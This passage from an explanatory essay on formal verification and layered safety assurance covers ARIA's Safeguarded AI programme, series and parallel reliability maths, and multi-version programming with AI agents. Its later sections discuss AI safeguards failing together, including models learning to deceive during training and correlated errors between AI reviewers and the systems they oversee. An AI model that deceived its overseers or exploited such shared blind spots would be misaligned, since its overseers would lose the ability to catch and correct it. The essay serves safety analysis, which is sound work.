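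In November 2025 the programme dropped a planned £18 million grant for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than expected, so ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. The money went instead to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

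Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* adds a political reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software and hardware. This is a considerable retreat from a framework for all powerful AI, but the new goal is much easier to test.

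Ammann also lists some of the critics' concerns as open problems. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them, a concern Dickson raised. What the new tools can achieve also still depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI agents are, even if nobody has to trust them blindly.

### Who audits the specifications

As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people examine both by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools are meant to help people express what they want, including knowledge they have never written down.

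Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could look for cases in which two candidate specifications differ. In the parental-leave example, it would pick out the employee with exactly one year of service. But a learned system then chooses which cases people see, and if it never generates the important one, the reviewers may become confident without good reason.

Planting errors can test the people who approve an AI agent's commands, and it can also show roughly how many errors remain in a specification. Suppose an organisation plants 20 errors, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 6 genuine ones. They found 75% of the planted errors, so the specification probably contained about 6/0.75 = 8 genuine errors, of which two remain. This estimate is too low if genuine errors are harder to find than planted ones. That is likely, because people can plant only the kinds of error they know about,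 which excludes assumptions nobody has thought of.

Some choices in a specification are value judgments. Engineers can calculate whether a plan keeps the yearly risk of a blackout below 1 in 1,000, but they can't calculate whether that risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to set such limits through collective deliberation, and Ammann's plan includes research on how to do that when the people affected disagree.

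### Cybersecurity first

The programme is starting with cybersecurity partly because the HACMS helicopter had already shown that verified software can withstand a determined attack. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Its world model would have to describe processors and network messages, which people designed and documented, rather than human bodies or economies.

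Proofs at this scale are now practical. Omohundro predicted in 2024 that AI would soon make it possible to produce them with few resources. Google DeepMind has since used AI agents to verify cryptographic code from the messaging app Signal. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the work took four weeks and covered key parts of the encryption protocol. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* notes that the verified C compiler CompCert took six years.

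The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program carries it out. They also wrote the first formal descriptions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's behaviour. So AI wrote much of the world model as well as the proof. Tom's Hardware reports that about 1% of the codebase went to people for review. If that means 1% of all the Lean code, it is 65,000 lines, which is a lot to read carefully.

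Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. The Signal work suggests that AI can already help with both when the system being modeled is a processor with a published manual, but it is not evidence that AI can do the same for a virus in a human body.

ARIA's current funding round will also test the assumptions behind the proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a verified security product, and £2 million to £3 million for a separate team that attacks the products. The attackers can use routes that the world model leaves out. If they get in through one, the proof will still be valid, but the developers will know which assumption to correct.

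## Whether layers of assurance add up or the weakest sets the limit

In most of the nine cases, the proof was correct and the problem came from one of its assumptions. People usually discovered this by testing the system, attacking it or investigating an accident, and seldom by rechecking the proof.

| Case | What the proof covers | Assumption that failed or came into doubt | How people found out |
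|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Core protocols of three distributed systems | The network, disk and connecting code behave as modelled | A deliberate search of the unproved parts |
| Collision avoidance | Single outputs of the ACAS Xu networks | Correct outputs keep the aircraft apart | A search backwards from collisions |
| Landing and taxiing | Safe control for any estimate within a contract | The camera and network always stay within it | Comparison with true positions, mostly in simulation |
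| Networks on chips | A network as a formula over real numbers | The chip computes that formula with those weights | Specially built networks and memory attacks |
| Side channels | Secrecy of a message's content; validity of a signature | Size and timing reveal nothing; the signing key is secret | Traffic analysis; a device on the memory bus |
| Monitors and partitions | Recovery by a fallback; isolation of one program from another | The monitor's readings and model are right; permitted data is harmless | Experiments with wrong models; invited attackers |
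| Formal rules for chatbots | A conclusion follows from formal rules | The rules and facts match the original text | Test questions with known answers |
| Human operators | ACAS X advisories, for a pilot who responds as modelled | People respond correctly and in time | Accident reports, radar data and a controlled experiment |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Proposed: an AI system's plans are safe in a world model | The world model includes everything that matters | Critics' arguments, since nobody has built the full system |

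Whether another layer would have helped depends on how the layers fit together. Engineers call a structure series if every part has to work, and parallel if one working part is enough.

### When every assumption has to hold

A guarantee based on a proof has a series structure. The specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the sensors and the world model all have to be right. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the chances that each assumption is false, then

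chance that the guarantee doesn't apply ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Ten assumptions that each hold with a probability of 99% all hold with a probability of at least 90%, whether or not they are independent. The figure is 90.4% (0.99¹⁰) if they are independent and 99% if they only ever fail together. So the weakest assumption sets an upper limit on the probability that all of them hold, but the actual probability can be well below that limit.

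The sum also shows where work is wasted. Suppose the chance of an error in a proof is one in a billion, and perception fails once in a thousand cases. The total is 0.001000001. A perfect proof would reduce it only to 0.001, while halving the perception failures would almost halve it.

In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) divides up the acceptable chance of a flaw in a simple verified part, which is at most about 1 in 10,000. Most of this budget goes to formal statements that don't mean what people intended and to gaps in what the proofs cover. Only 1 in 100,000 goes to an unsound proof tool, which Rushby considers a distant third based on personal experience.

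The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems partly support this. Gaps were the main problem, but the tools had slightly more bugs than the specifications. Rushby also knew of no case where a major verification system had accepted a false theorem and damage had resulted. A budget for proofs from an untrusted AI system should probably set aside more for the checker, because Lean's kernel accepted false theorems in 2026.

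All of this limits what people can guarantee, but actual safety may be better. Rushby splits the chance of failure into two factors:

chance of failure = chance that the software is flawed × chance that flawed software fails in use.

The second factor can be small. In the simulated landings, some position estimates broke the contract without causing a single failure in the accepted conditions. Other people found flaws in some of Rushby's formal specifications, but none of the flaws made a theorem false. A broken assumption removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause harm. Any claim to the better safety record then has to be supported by tests or operating experience.

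### When one working layer is enough

If either of two layers can prevent the harm, and each fails independently once in a thousand cases, both fail together once in a million cases.

This multiplication is attractive because nobody can test for very low failure rates. Under aviation rules, a function should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates either. To show that two programs almost never fail together, a team would have to run them together for about as long as testing the complete system would take.

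Independence also fails if the layers share a part. If both depend on a sensor that fails once in 10,000 cases, the chance of harm is about

0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000101,

which is a hundred times worse than one in a million. A third layer that uses the same sensor would bring this down only to 0.0001. The sensor is in series with the whole group of layers, so its failure rate is a floor for the system. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several layers at once.

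The shared part can also be a specification. In an earlier paper, Rushby discusses safety arguments that combine a proof with testing. The two aren't fully separate evidence, because the testers get their expected results from the same specification that the proof uses. In one illustration, those expected results have a 95% chance of being right if the specification is correct and a 2% chance if it isn't. A program could therefore pass both the proof and the tests because of one mistake in the specification. The paper also reports Littlewood and Wright's finding that if a program passes harder and harder tests without a failure, an assessor may have reason to become more suspicious of the tests rather than more confident in the program.

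### Why separate teams fail in the same places

Engineers have tried to get independent layers by having separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this isn't enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a task that fail in situation x. Two programs written separately both fail in that situation with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all situations,

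chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if all situations are equally difficult, which is hardly ever true, so the programs tend to fail together even if the teams never spoke to each other.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that 1% of situations defeat each layer 90% of the time, and that the layers never fail otherwise. For a vision network, these might be situations with fog or a low sun. Each layer fails in 0.9% of all cases, so independence would suggest a joint failure rate of 0.009², or 0.0081%. The actual rate is

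0.01 × 0.9² = 0.81%,

a hundred times higher. The second layer has achieved almost nothing, and even ten such layers would all fail together in 0.35% of cases.

In this example, a majority vote among three programs is less reliable than a single program. In the hard situations, at least two of the three are wrong 97.2% of the time, so the vote fails in 0.97% of all cases, compared with 0.9% for a single program. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting can't increase the average failure rate as long as no situation causes more than half of the programs to fail. They also give a hypothetical example in which even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to get below one failure in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes 17.

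### Students and AI agents write the same program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same requirements. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million inputs.

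The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed together far more often than chance would explain. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. These 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

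Most of the shared failures came from one requirement, which was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is far larger than it needs to be. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both had failures, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

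Voting still made the system about three times as reliable. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times, because voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the most common one. If the programs had failed independently, so that their failure probabilities could simply be multiplied, the average for a group would have been about 0.3 (calculated from the published figures), an improvement of more than a thousandfold over a single program.

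None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Picking the right agent would have been better than voting in this experiment, but nobody could have told from the 200 acceptance tests which agent that was. The experiment covers a single task with one program per combination, so the factor of three may not apply to other software.

### A tested channel beside a possibly perfect one

Multiplication is justified in a special case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it has no mistakes. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

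Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails when the system needs it, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The argument is short:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
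3. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B either contains a fault or it doesn't, and this doesn't change from one situation to the next. If A fails today, that says nothing about whether B contains a fault.
5. The two chances can therefore be multiplied, and the system fails with probability at most p_A × p_B.

Step 4 avoids Eckhardt and Lee's problem. A difficult situation makes two ordinary programs more likely to fail together, but it can't create a fault in a program that has none.

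The bound holds only if the channels share almost no machinery and each can make the system safe on its own. "Perfect" has to mean free of critical failures in real use, so a valid proof is not enough if the specification is wrong. The estimate of p_A has to come from tests that resemble real operation. The bound also uses the true values of p_A and p_B, which nobody knows, so an assessor has to estimate them. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels, and then the two estimates are no longer independent.

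Littlewood and Rushby deal with these shared doubts by adding a term C for anything that could defeat both channels:

chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible value for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B. The result is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance has a similar floor, with a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 on what anyone may claim about common-cause faults.

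Littlewood and Rushby say this could mean either that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability or that C is too crude, because it mixes real common causes with an assessor's doubts. They also cite another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, with the motto "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 cases, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million cases. The two claimed probabilities multiply, as they would for parallel layers, and the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, as they would for assumptions in series.

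Simplicity and proof help here because they support a claim of perfection. Testing can show that a program rarely fails, but not that it never will. A proof covers easy and difficult situations alike. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of P_B from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible, though they admit that nobody has experience estimating it. The seL4 kernel's clean record in its verified code is encouraging, but the wrong formulas in libcrux's verified specifications show that an assessor also has to examine how the verification was done. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

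The bound suits AI systems in one respect, because it uses only the failure rate of channel A, so A can be a neural network that nobody understands. A suitable channel B is harder to find. A monitor for a braking car can have perfect code, but it must also detect whether the road is clear. Littlewood and Rushby argue that perfection is the wrong idea for such a judgement, because an indicator of something in the outside world works better in some situations than in others. The monitor's reading of the road can therefore be reliable but not perfect, and fog may make it fail at the same time as the network.

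### False alarms

Adding parallel layers also adds false alarms, because any layer that can stop the system can stop it unnecessarily. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive but safe, whereas a false alarm in an aircraft can be dangerous.

In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 was in a series of stalls when a monitor detected roll rates above 40 degrees a second. The rates were real, but the monitor's designers had considered them impossible, so it treated them as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument screens for a while. The monitor met its requirements, but those requirements were wrong for an aircraft in a stall.

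Attempts to avoid false alarms can also destroy independence. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could warn the crew, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. One mistaken judgement that a fuel computer was healthy therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. They suggest instead monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

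A monitor therefore needs evidence both that it catches dangers and that it rarely raises false alarms. For missed dangers, Littlewood and Rushby consider a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect good enough in many systems. For false alarms with serious consequences, that chance may have to be one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one. The rule checker for chatbots has a milder problem with false alarms, since requiring three translations to agree also blocked many correct answers.

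### What an attacker changes

All these calculations treat failures as accidents, but an attacker tries to cause them on purpose. Rushby notes that testers of secure systems deliberately target the assumptions behind the proofs, because these are "the most attractive points of attack".

An attacker makes the weakest assumption in a series structure even more important, because a condition that would arise by chance once in a billion hours may arise every time if someone can cause it. The useful measure is then how much effort each assumption takes to break. In TEE.fail, breaking the secrecy of the signing key took much less effort than breaking the cryptography would have.

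In a parallel structure, an attacker has to get past every layer, which can be much harder than getting past one. But the attacker can also choose the situation. In the example with 1% of difficult situations, two layers fail together in 0.81% of cases in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows which situations are difficult and uses only those succeeds 81% of the time. Having different bugs in different layers doesn't necessarily protect the system either, as the false Collatz proof showed.

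Littlewood and Rushby's bound is useful when a system is under attack, provided that "perfect" includes resistance to attacks. If an attacker can make channel A fail at will, p_A is 1 and the bound becomes p_B. The learned or complicated layer then adds no protection, so protection depends entirely on whether the simple layer is free of faults. The HACMS helicopter was close to this situation. The attackers already controlled the camera software, but the verified partition still resisted them.

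### AI safeguards with the same blind spots

AI developers also rely on layers, which they call "defence in depth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate why correlated failures matter with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

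They then compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three techniques that are easy to add to current systems came out almost the same. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if:

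- AI abilities grow too far or too suddenly,
- models learn to deceive early in training,
- training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere,
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, or
- models behave differently in situations unlike their training.

The last condition threatens six of the seven techniques. A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations directly. Dung and Mai judge that only this last condition threatens both.

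This analysis is explicitly exploratory and rests on judgement instead of measurement. A condition that could defeat three techniques may not defeat all three on the same occasion. The comparison is still a sensible way to choose layers, because a mediocre safeguard with unusual weaknesses may add more than a good one that fails where the others do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or basic architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

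Better models may make more similar mistakes because they have only the hard questions left to get wrong, or because some wrong answers are nearly right and therefore easy to choose. The second study found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the trend. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and current models may differ. But if the trend has continued, stronger AI reviewers find more mistakes overall but are less independent of the AI systems they review.

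*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to software. When models from one family write, protect and test a program, a flaw that they all tend to overlook can pass through every stage, so the three stages count as only one layer of assurance against it. Using a different model family may help, but the shared geometry mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment suggests that we shouldn't assume it will.

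Failures can also be correlated between people and AI systems. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers did even worse than usual on the commands that the automated check missed. But the testers added so little as a second layer mainly because they did poorly overall.

### Which remedies suit which cases

Seven of the nine cases are mainly series structures: verified software, collision avoidance, landing and taxiing, networks on chips, side channels, formal rules for chatbots, and Guaranteed Safe AI. In these, the weakest assumption limits the overall assurance, and another proof about a part that already works changes little. The most direct remedy is to remove an assumption. Checking seL4's compiled code removed the need to trust the compiler, and integer arithmetic can remove the assumption about the order in which a chip adds numbers. The ACAS Xu networks lacked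 a proof about whole encounters, which no amount of redundancy would have replaced.

If an assumption has to stay, engineers can loosen it, as with the braking car's safety margin or a conservative world model. They can also measure how often each assumption fails and start with the one that fails most often. In the landing system, they would work on the camera and network long before the proof checker. For the chatbot rules, they would have people review the translated policy.

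Redundancy works best when engineers add it at the weakest point. Adding a second distance sensor of a different type can keep a system from depending on a single fragile assumption. Repeating a calculation on another chip similarly protects against hardware errors, but not against mistakes in the program.

Monitors and partitions are the clearest parallel structures. A vehicle can survive a bad command from its neural network if the monitor works, and a helicopter can survive hijacked camera software if the partition works. It makes sense to put a lot of effort into proof in these designs, because the verified layer is the one that might be perfect. That layer should be simple, have its own sensors where possible, and run where the learned component can't change it. A monitor's sensors, model and fallback are still in series, so the monitor can be only as good as the weakest of them.

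Human operators can be in series or in parallel with other layers. The ACAS X proof holds only if the pilot responds in time, so the pilot is in series with the software, and it helps to design for slower and less obedient pilots. A user who reviews an AI agent's commands is in parallel with the automated check, and it helps to give that user the decisions that people are good at and the check is not.

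Engineers should test the layers of any parallel structure together on the same cases and count the joint failures, rather than test each layer separately and multiply the failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that two layers fail together less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 independent, representative cases without a joint failure, which many teams could run. Showing a rate below one in a billion the same way would take about three billion cases, so claims at that level have to rely on a layer simple enough to be perfect.
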